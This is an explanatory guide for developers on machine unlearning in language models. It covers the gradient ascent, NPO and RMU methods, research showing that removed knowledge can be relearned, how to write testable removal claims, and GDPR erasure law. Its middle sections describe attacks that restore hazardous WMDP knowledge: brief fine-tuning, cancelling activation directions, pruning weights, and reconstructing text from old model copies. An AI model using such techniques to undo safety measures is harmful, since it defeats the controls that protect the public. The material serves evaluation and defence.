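# Relying on machine unlearning for safety or privacy when removed knowledge can be relearned: guidelines for developers

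## What unlearning changes in a model, and how relearning reverses it

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained AI model behave as if it lacked some chosen data or knowledge. Interest in it began with privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their records, because a record is hard to delete from a model that has memorised it. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to copyrighted books and to knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. But a little further training, often on text that looks harmless, can bring the removed knowledge back, which is called relearning. This matters to anyone deciding whether to release an unlearned model, or whether to believe a company that says a person's data has gone.

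A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the token that actually came next in the training text slightly more probable. What a model learns about one person is spread across weights it also uses for everything else, so nobody can find that information and delete it. Fine-tuning repeats these steps on a finished model with a small additional dataset. Removing knowledge and recovering it are both forms of fine-tuning.

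*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, comes from Kuwait City and wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then has to remove ten of the authors, including Al-Kuwaiti. The forget set is the 200 pairs about those ten. The retain set is the other 3,800 pairs, plus any other data or abilities that should survive unlearning. The base model is the fine-tuned model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the result.

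### Retraining and approximation

One sure way to remove information about Al-Kuwaiti is to discard the base model and train again on the retain set alone. The new model is never trained on information about him, so it has none to leak. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define unlearning as successful when the model behaves like one that was never trained on the forget set. A model given the same training without the forget set is called a reference model when it is used for comparison.

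Building the reference model for *TOFU* takes little compute, because the developer only has to repeat the fine-tuning. But hardly anyone will retrain a large model on trillions of tokens to honour one deletion request. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) add a second obstacle in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a review of more than 180 papers. Outside auditors usually have no access to a developer's training data, so they could not build the retrained model even if somebody else paid for it.

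Most work therefore uses approximate unlearning. The developer takes the base model and fine-tunes it for a comparatively short while against the forget set, in the hope of landing somewhere near the model that retraining would have produced. Retraining carries a guarantee that this shortcut lacks. The approximate method starts from weights that did absorb the data, and it adjusts them until the answers look right. At that point the weights may have lost the information, or they may still hold it while the model no longer produces it. The second case is suppression, and the usual measurements cannot tell it from the first. They record how badly the model now does on the forget set and how well it still does on the retain set. (Both are necessary. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question does splendidly on the first measure and is useless.)

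### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Three methods come up again and again in the experiments on relearning. Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training pushes up the log-probability of the correct text, and gradient ascent runs the same machinery backwards on the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where θ stands for the weights and π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after question *x*. With each step the true titles of Al-Kuwaiti's books become less likely answers to a question about them.

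The loss in this formula has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training on an answer the model has already lost therefore keeps changing the weights about as much as before. Zhang and colleagues called the result catastrophic collapse. In their *TOFU* runs, the model's performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Even the measure of forgetting improved only briefly before getting worse again.

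Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is their repair. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and it keeps only the worse answer, which here is the one to forget:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

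The fraction, *r*, is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the base model. It starts at 1, and as it falls the loss flattens out towards zero, so examples the model has already unlearned contribute little to further updates. Each example's gradient is the one gradient ascent would give, multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1+*r*^β). With β at 1, the gradient for an answer that has become a hundred times less likely is scaled down to about 2%. A smaller β weakens this effect, and as β approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by adding a second term that rewards good prediction on the retain set. With this term, they could make a model forget half of the *TOFU* authors, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

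Gradient ascent and NPO both work on the probabilities that come out of the model at the end. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on its interior. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for removing hazardous knowledge. As text passes through a model, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, and the next layer works from those. RMU trains a few of the early layers so that text on the forbidden subject produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while other text produces the same activations as before:

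$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{base}}(t)\big\|^2$$

In this formula, *M*(*t*) is the activation for token *t* at the chosen layer, **u** is the random vector, *c* sets its size, and α weights the second term. When the subject comes up, the later layers receive noise. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that once certain keywords appear in a prompt, a published RMU model distorts the activations for every following token.

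Gradient ascent and NPO penalise an answer's probability, and RMU penalises the activations at one intermediate layer. None of the three losses measures what the weights still store. Training can therefore lower any of them by removing the knowledge or by preventing the model from retrieving it, and preventing retrieval may well take a smaller change to the weights.

### Relearning and ordinary learning

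For testing, relearning means the return of unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on data that does not itself contain that knowledge. The data must not contain it because any model can learn a fact from a text that states it. A reference model that had never been trained on anything about Al-Kuwaiti would soon learn which books he wrote if it were fine-tuned on a list of them, but that would reveal nothing about unlearning. Some early tests blurred this distinction. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point to one that fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter novels and then asked it questions that anyone could answer from those novels, such as who Harry Potter's friends are.

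Hu and colleagues tested whether a model could relearn removed knowledge from data that left out the answers. They used gradient ascent to remove the ten *TOFU* authors from a small model, Phi-1.5. Then they fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the others. Before unlearning, the model could complete a sentence about Al-Kuwaiti's famous books with *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, it produced "Tensor Law" and a string of nonsense. After 30 steps of fine-tuning on text that named only *Promise by the Seine*, it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. By 48 steps it had begun to overfit and produced "Promise by the River Algiers", so a longer attack does not always work better.

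As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on the invented authors. It produced none of the hidden titles after 30, 48 or 60 steps, while the unlearned model had success rates of 40%, 30% and 20% at those points. Since the fine-tuning text could not have supplied the titles, they must have remained in the unlearned model's weights.

### Why one fact brings back another

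Hu and colleagues used a very simple experiment to find out how training on one title can restore a different one. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on long lists of common first names until it had memorised them exactly. The lists that would become the forget set contained one pair, "Anthony Mark", in several places. They then made the model unlearn those lists until it never produced the pair.

For the relearning step, they trained the model on the same lists, each cut off right after "Anthony", and that text never contained "Mark". They then gave the model 100 new prompts, each a random series of names ending in "Anthony", and counted how often it completed the pair. They repeated the procedure while changing how many times the pair appeared in the original text, to vary how strongly the model had linked the two names.

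| Length of relearning | 1 repetition of the pair | 3 repetitions | 5 repetitions | 7 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues also tracked the model's loss on each name separately. As the loss on "Anthony" fell during relearning, so did the loss on "Mark", although no training example contained that name. They attribute this to the unlearning loss, which lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This can make both names improbable while leaving intact the model's association between "Anthony" and the "Mark" that follows it. When fine-tuning makes "Anthony" probable again, the surviving association makes "Mark" probable too.

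Real training corpora contain many such associations, because they repeatedly mention an author's books together or a microbe along with its properties. On this account, the facts that appear together most often are the easiest to recover. The zero at 17 steps in the single-repetition column is weak evidence that a single mention has been erased, because with three repetitions the figure rose from 1% after 12 steps to 23% after 17.

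The choice of relearning text made a large difference. In the same setting, English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, lists of English women's names in 20% of cases, and both Japanese text ending in "Anthony" and pure gibberish in 9%. Hu and colleagues concluded that text works better the more closely it relates to the forget set.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They argue that it matters less whether the relearning data shares a topic with the forgotten data than whether it shares a sentence form. They tested this on *TOFU* by trying to recover the forgotten authors' full names. One relearning set held other facts about those authors. The second held questions in the exact form "What is the full name of the author born in...", but about different people. On a model unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent,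 training on the first set recovered none of the names even after many steps, while training on the second recovered them after a few.

Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier benchmark that had attributed relearning to the topic of the retraining text. Its relearning sets differed in size, so models trained on the larger sets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and compared the best scores reached during training, models retrained on *Lorem ipsum* filler scored about as well on a Harry Potter test as models retrained on text about Harry Potter.

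The older figures cannot separate the effect of form from that of subject, because Hu and colleagues' lists of women's names resembled the forget set in both. Even so, a customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on innocent records could unintentionally undo the removal, simply because those records have the same layout as the ones the developer removed.

### Recovering hazardous knowledge

The case for unlearning as a safety measure rests on removing dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure such knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. They could make it public because the questions cover material that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about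 25%. According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores badly probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, although one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows.

Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent, NPO and three related methods to remove the biology and security material from two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took 15 of the benchmark's questions, found public articles on the subjects mentioned in them, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background that left out the answers. In case the first pass had let any answers through, they had GPT-4 check the paragraphs and cut any text that contained them. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the remaining text.

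The test used 70 multiple-choice questions, 40 from biology and 30 from security, with the four options removed so that the model had to write its own answers. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. With gradient ascent applied to all the weights, the average score was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning.

A further comparison used Zephyr-7B with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The base model scored 5.92. Unlearning lowered the score to 1.67 with gradient ascent and to 1, the lowest possible grade, with NPO. Relearning raised the scores to 5.2 and 5.08, respectively. That recovered about 83% of the lost score in both cases, so NPO gave no extra protection even though it had lowered the score further.

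Hu and colleagues say that unlearning through LoRA is easier to reverse than unlearning that changes every weight. This is plausible because LoRA alters the model through a small number of parameters, while the original weights and everything they encoded remain. But their figures do not demonstrate it. The recovery from 1.27 to 6.2 after unlearning that changed every weight was, if anything, larger than the recovery under LoRA, and they published no comparison that held the rest of the procedure constant. Developers have reason to be wary of using LoRA for unlearning, but that reason is based more on how LoRA works than on measurements.

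The study has other weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote and filtered the relearning texts and graded the answers. Its grades reflect how well an answer seems to address the question, which is weaker evidence than an expert's judgment that the answer is right. Relearning also failed on some questions. In one biology case, the base model's answer scored 6, but the relearned model misread the question and scored 1. More seriously, the WMDP experiment lacks the control that worked so well for Al-Kuwaiti's books. Hu and colleagues ran that control only on *TOFU*, the name lists and Harry Potter, and some doubt remains about whether tests of this kind partly re-teach the answers.

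A smaller experiment of theirs helps separate the effect of further training from the effect of the text's content. After gradient ascent, a model scored 24.67% on the multiple-choice questions, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on gibberish left it at 25.05%. Fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised it to 47.79%, and German paragraphs of the same kind raised it to 43.76%. So further training alone was not enough, and the content of the text mattered. The German result is also a little hard to reconcile with the idea that sentence form is the main cause.

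Relearning raised an RMU model's multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the base model's 51.8%, but the score for its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers were a single token repeated. When Hu and colleagues reset the corrupted layer to zero before fine-tuning, the written score rose to 4.84. This requires knowing which layer RMU altered. A developer who looked only at written answers after plain fine-tuning would have concluded that RMU had resisted relearning, even though most of the knowledge could be recovered with a small repair.

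Łucki and colleagues put RMU through a harder test, using Zephyr-7B and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. The base model scored 64.4% and the RMU model 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the forget set raised the RMU model's score to 62.4%. Those examples were abstracts of scientific papers, too few to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, but they did come from the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set gave a less ambiguous result, because that set by construction has no overlap with the forget set. The score rose to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the lost accuracy, and general ability dropped by less than two percentage points. At their settings, ten examples amount to 30 training steps.

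| Method (Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology) | Before fine-tuning | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The last row shows a model trained to decline questions on the subject, without any attempt to remove knowledge. This training was harder to undo than RMU. NPO was the hardest of the three to undo, but it had already lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about six points, compared with one point for RMU. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

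Two further experiments by Łucki and colleagues involved no training, and they are perhaps the best evidence that RMU suppresses knowledge without removing it. In the first, they compared the activations of the base model and the RMU model, calculated the average direction in which RMU had shifted them at each layer, and cancelled that direction while the model ran. The score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the base model's. When they estimated the direction without access to the base model, the score reached 54.6%. In the second experiment, they deleted 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, which cannot add knowledge of biology, and the score rose to 54.0%.

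Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for models that stay on a company's servers, where outsiders see only the output. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they gave themselves more access than RMU's designers had in mind. They respond that capable models with published weights are now common, and that anyone who downloads one has all the access needed for these experiments.

Both groups' WMDP results date from 2024 and come from models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Later methods resist relearning for longer. For instance, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning it, which suppressed relearning and did less damage to the rest of the model.

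## Stating what must be gone and who might try to recover it

The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues attacked scored close to chance on hazardous biology until they fine-tuned it on ten harmless examples. If its developer had claimed that the knowledge was removed, that would have been true only for people who could query the model but not train it. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), an unlearning method's guarantee is only as strong as the attackers it has been tested against. To make a claim that others can check, a developer therefore has to specify the knowledge removed, who might try to recover it, the resources they may use (the attack budget) and the comparison that decides whether they succeeded.

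Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write such a claim as three inequalities:

$$V_{p,a,h}\le\epsilon_p,\qquad Q_h\ge\eta,\qquad D_h\le\kappa$$

*V* is how much of the target remains along one route *p* (such as the model's own answers or a search index behind it), for a person with access *a*, at a time *h* after unlearning. *Q* is how well the model still does its other work, and *D* is how much else has changed. The developer has to fix the limits before judging the results. The first inequality must hold for every route, kind of access and time that the claim covers, so success against some attacks does not make up for failure against another. Any part of the claim that nobody tested is unsupported.

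In words, a claim could read:

> Someone with [access] and [attack budget] can recover at most [limit] of [these facts], compared with [a model that never learned them] after the same fine-tuning. The model keeps [these abilities] to within [margin]. We tested [version] on [date].

This wording is inferred from those conditions and the relearning experiments, not prescribed by Xu and colleagues. One suitable measure for the comparison is the recovery fraction. The tester fine-tunes the base, reference and unlearned models in the same way, then tests them on held-out facts, the part of the forget set left out of that fine-tuning. If the base model scores 60%, the reference model 30% and the unlearned model 36%, the unlearned model has regained 6 of the 30 points between reference and base, a recovery fraction of 20%.

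Tests can refute a claim like this, but they cannot prove it. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes an auditor that tries to tell whether particular examples were in a model's training data. Its success sets a lower bound on ε, a number that is small when unlearning is good. Two methods with mathematical guarantees passed the audit, while gradient ascent on the forget set and fine-tuning on the retain set failed by a wide margin. The experiments used only a set of small images and some text by Shakespeare.

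Outsiders are in a still weaker position. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to them. Anyone judging another company's claim should therefore ask how the company filled in each bracket and ask for the supporting test records.

### Removal and suppression are different goals

A developer first has to state what knowledge must be gone, and the word "unlearning" is too ambiguous to do this. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that people use it for two goals. Removal means that certain training data no longer influence the weights, while suppression means that certain content does not appear in the output. Retraining without the data achieves removal, as do some schemes that a developer must build in before the original training. Bogen and colleagues class most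 methods for language models, including NPO, as suppression.

The relearning experiments showed that suppressing knowledge does not guarantee its removal. A less obvious problem is that a model may still output information after developers delete it from the training data. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which the training data cont

ain, from latent information, which a model can derive from that data. Suppose one training text mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may then state that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Nobody can find and delete that statement from the training data, because no text contains it.

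Their safety example is high-school chemistry, which is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Deleting every text on toxic molecules would leave the means of deriving them in place, but deleting school chemistry would ruin the model for students. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that models may reconstruct synthesis routes by recombining harmless knowledge they have kept.

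Neither work measures how often a model manages such a derivation, and Bogen and colleagues concede that knowing a formula is far from having the finished substance. But they do cite an observed case from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, yet it still produces recognisable versions of Mickey Mouse, because people had licensed their own photographs that included him.

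The strength of this argument depends on the kind of knowledge removed. A model may be able to derive a formula from general rules, but once a street address is really gone, the model can only guess it, because nothing else in the data implies it. A claim that specific facts are gone is therefore easier to defend than a claim about a subject or an ability. It is also easier to test, because a list of 400 questions has a clear scope, whereas people can disagree about what "virology" covers.

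In Bogen and colleagues' other example, a user who already has a removed document pastes it into the prompt, and the model can reason about it much as if it had never been removed. *UnUnlearning* (2024) named this "ununlearning" and concluded that developers would need content filters even after exact removal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe experimental support for this concern, in which a model ignorant of biological threats answered questions about them effectively when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filters also have problems, since anyone who has the weights can switch them off, and a filter that blocks someone's phone number may have to store the number.

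Unlearning can still make unwanted output less likely, and Bogen and colleagues accept it as one reasonable effort alongside filters, usage policies and licences. They expect courts and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and they think each method should be judged against the specific law or policy it is meant to serve. Their argument rules out any promise about what a model could ever produce, but developers can still make a narrower claim if it names the facts to be removed and states whether it covers text supplied in the prompt.

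### Who might try, and with what

The next table lists what people with different kinds of access can do to a model. The tests in the last column are inferred from attacks that researchers have carried out with each kind.

| Who | What they can do | Tests the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users who only send prompts | Ask in any wording, language or format, as often as they like, and paste in text | Rephrased questions and repeated sampling; a separate test with the removed text in the prompt |
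| Customers of a fine-tuning service | Also train the model on data they upload, within the service's limits | Relearning tests through the service at its highest limits, with ordinary customer data and with data chosen to recover the knowledge |
| Anyone who downloads open weights | Train without limit, edit or compress the weights, alter activations, disable filters, share the result | Relearning tests at rising budgets, on all weights and with LoRA; attacks on weights and activations; tests of compressed copies |
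| A thief or insider | Do all that a downloader can, perhaps with the base model, saved outputs or the forget set in hand | The downloader's tests; attacks that compare the model before and after unlearning; a check on every surviving copy |
| The developer | Fine-tune, update or compress the model for unrelated reasons | The same held-out questions after every material change |

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that unlearning methods struggle to withstand even the weakest of these attackers, who can only ask simple questions in various formats, without specially optimised prompts.

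Customers of a fine-tuning service never see the weights, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such services can override a hosted model's safeguards. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had unlearned a set of business questions recovered them after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), however, unlearned models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text still scored well below the base model on WMDP. A developer will not know which result applies to its own model without testing it.

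Open-weight models are the hardest case. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Some defences have held for several hundred steps against attacks by outside researchers, but Casper and colleagues add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use a published model into four tiers, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's. A skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else. A developer's claim about unlearning therefore has to hold against the strongest attacker the developer considers realistic, even if very few such attackers exist.

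*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) gave 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker's budget. A developer can't enforce any such limit, because the attacker decides how long to train after the developer has committed to a defence and released the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences against harmful fine-tuning to four open models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, three times over, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

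These defences mostly protect a model's refusals and do not try to erase facts. One defence also kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks damaged the model's general ability. The point about budgets still applies to unlearning. Zloczower and colleagues recall a check from older work on attacks against machine learning, in which the tester doubles the number of attack steps to see whether success still rises. If it does, the original test stopped too early.

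OpenAI specified an attacker when it assessed the risks of releasing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves and also gave the model a web browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company wanted to answer: whether an attacker could bring the model up to its "High" danger threshold, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

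The answer to the first question was no, and on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. A reference model helps establish whether unlearning worked, while a comparison with public models indicates how much difference unlearning makes to an attacker who could download another model.

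A thief or insider may have a copy of the model from before unlearning, which someone who downloads only the finished model does not. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained model on a full dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set to produce a second model. They assumed an attacker who knows the first half of each removed text and wants the rest. On one benchmark, with the small model Phi-1.5, the attacker could complete 0.4% of the texts exactly using the second model alone, 10.1% using the first alone, and 22.4% using both. With the larger Llama2-7b, the first model alone gave 38.4% and both together gave 43.8%, so most of the danger came from the old copy itself.

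*TRACE* (2026) recovers removed text without already knowing its first half. Approximate unlearning changes the stored numbers for the tokens it trains on, which reveals the vocabulary of the forget set. The attack assembles those tokens into sentences that are likely under the old model, from before unlearning, but not under the new one. On *TOFU*, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it reconstructed at least 90% of the removed samples in full for each of six unlearning methods. Companies often keep both models for audits or in case they need to reverse an update, so a developer making a privacy claim has to state what happened to the old one.

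Developers can also restore removed knowledge by accident when they train the model further. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that became generally worse at answering questions after unlearning a set of news articles. Ordinary instruction training on a public dataset restored this ability, but it also restored knowledge from the articles, even though the dataset was unlikely to contain that knowledge. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release change materially.

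### Two invented cases

In case A, a company wants to publish the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its biologists have written 1,000 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and the company has unlearned the material behind them. Its claim reads:

> Someone who downloads the weights, knows how we unlearned them and spends up to $50,000 on computing can reach a recovery fraction of at most 10% on 400 held-out virology questions, measured against our stand-in reference model after the same fine-tuning. Scores in general biology and medicine stay within two points of the base model's. The claim does not cover answers that a user supplies in the prompt.

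The budget includes failed attempts. It is far larger than the attacks described by Casper and colleagues required and far smaller than the budget OpenAI assumed, and the company has to be ready to defend that choice. The reference model is a weakness. A full-sized model trained without virology would be ideal, but a company that had one could publish it and would not need unlearning. The company instead uses a model of the same design, trained on a smaller collection of text with the virology filtered out.

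In case B, a company runs an assistant on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune it. A former client, Ines Varga, asks for the deletion of her records. These are 60 support conversations containing her address, her phone number and details of an illness, and the company had used them with many others to fine-tune the assistant. Its claim reads:

> Nobody who prompts the assistant, or fine-tunes it through our service with up to 50,000 examples, can obtain Ms Varga's details from it more often than from a reference model we fine-tuned without her records. The assistant answers other customers' questions as well as before. We repeat the test after every update. We have deleted her conversations, all saved outputs containing her details and every earlier model we trained on her records.

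The company can build this reference model because the records were added at a late stage of training that takes fairly little compute. Whether it should simply deploy that model is a question of method. The claim is worded "no more often than the reference model" because any model may produce the right phone number by chance. A model may also infer an illness from the records of similar people when a user supplies Ms Varga's age and address. Bogen and colleagues raise this possibility, and deleting her own records would not prevent it.

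The last sentence of the claim is there because of the thief and the insider. It is harder to meet than it looks because it has to cover the models that customers have already fine-tuned from the old version. Xu and colleagues add that information can survive outside the model, in search indexes, caches and an assistant's stored memories, so the company has to check those separately before it tells Ms Varga that her data is gone.

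## What law and official guidance require

If the company in case B serves people in the European Union, Ms Varga's request falls under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, reviewed how organisations apply the article. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds: the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose; the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis exists; the person successfully objects to the processing; the organisation processed the data unlawfully; another law requires erasure; or an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

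Ms Varga is a former client, so the first ground for erasure probably applies. An organisation may still refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. Tax law may oblige the company to keep her invoices, but that seems unlikely to justify keeping details of her illness in an AI assistant. The EDPB found that some organisations apply the exceptions automatically, without assessing the individual case.

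A company must reply to a removal request within one month. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or it has many to handle, provided it tells the person who made the request. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but they have often been much smaller. The Dutch authority, for example, fined one company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests.

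### Whether the weights contain personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention AI models. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took roughly the position that storing a language model does not amount to processing personal data. The model stores numbers that relate fragments of words to each other, and no fragment or number refers to a person by itself. On this view, people can exercise their rights only over what goes into the model and what comes out, so the company has to clean up only its training data and the assistant's outputs.

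Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous, because the national authorities had no common position. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that some are and some are not. It accepts that models usually hold no separate records that anyone could isolate. But information can still relate to a person when a machine has encoded it, and training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in a form that someone can extract.

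The disagreement is over whether to look at how a model stores information or at what people can get out of it. The relearning experiments favour the second approach. No individual weight in Hu and colleagues' model stood for *Le Petit Sultan*, yet the model produced the title again after a few steps of training on other text. The Hamburg argument does include a useful warning, also found in *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), that a model is not the same thing as its training data. The company's model may never have memorised Ms Varga's address, so the company has to examine the model itself.

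The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Those means depend on the model and its training data, who can get access, what other information they have, the cost and the available technology. A public model therefore needs tougher testing than one that only employees can use.

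Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A company that unlearns one person's records can easily overlook this. Even if the company removed Ms Varga's conversations perfectly, the other clients' conversations would remain, so it could say that it had dealt with her request but not that the assistant was anonymous.

According to the EDPB, passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Its open-ended list of examples includes attempts to establish whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) and to reconstruct the data, but not fine-tuning a model and then questioning it. An attack that takes a few dozen training steps seems reasonably likely to be used against open weights or through a fine-tuning service. This is an inference from the EDPB's criteria, and an authority might disagree if the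 attacker would need unusual data or access.

The company also needs records of which attackers it considered, who tested the model, when and how they tested it, and what they found. If an authority cannot confirm from these records that the anonymisation was effective, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

These criteria may change. In July 2026 the Board adopted the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a draft for public consultation, which closed on 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If this applies to model weights, an unlearned model could be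 personal data for the company, which still has the old version to compare it with, but not for a customer who has neither the old version nor any way to train the new one.

The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on data stored under pseudonyms. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the campaign group noyb reads the same text as narrowing the definition. noyb also objects to a new article that would presume that a company's interest in using personal data for AI outweighs the individual's. People would keep a right to object in specific cases, and a successful objection is one of the grounds for erasure. The European Parliament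 had not yet adopted a position, so none of this is law.

### What an authority can order

People exercise the right to erasure by making a request, but an authority can also act on its own initiative. Where a company has trained a model on data it had no right to use, the EDPB says that authorities may fine it, temporarily restrict the processing or make it erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate to the risk to individuals, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data and what is technically and financially feasible. The EDPB adds that an authority may also consider how the company could repair the damage, such as by retraining.

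A company that unlawfully trained a model on personal data has a strong incentive to say that unlearning made the model anonymous. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, provided that running it involves no processing of personal data, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The EDPB adds that asserting anonymity is not enough. A business that acquires a model from someone else must also check its origins appropriately, including whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law.

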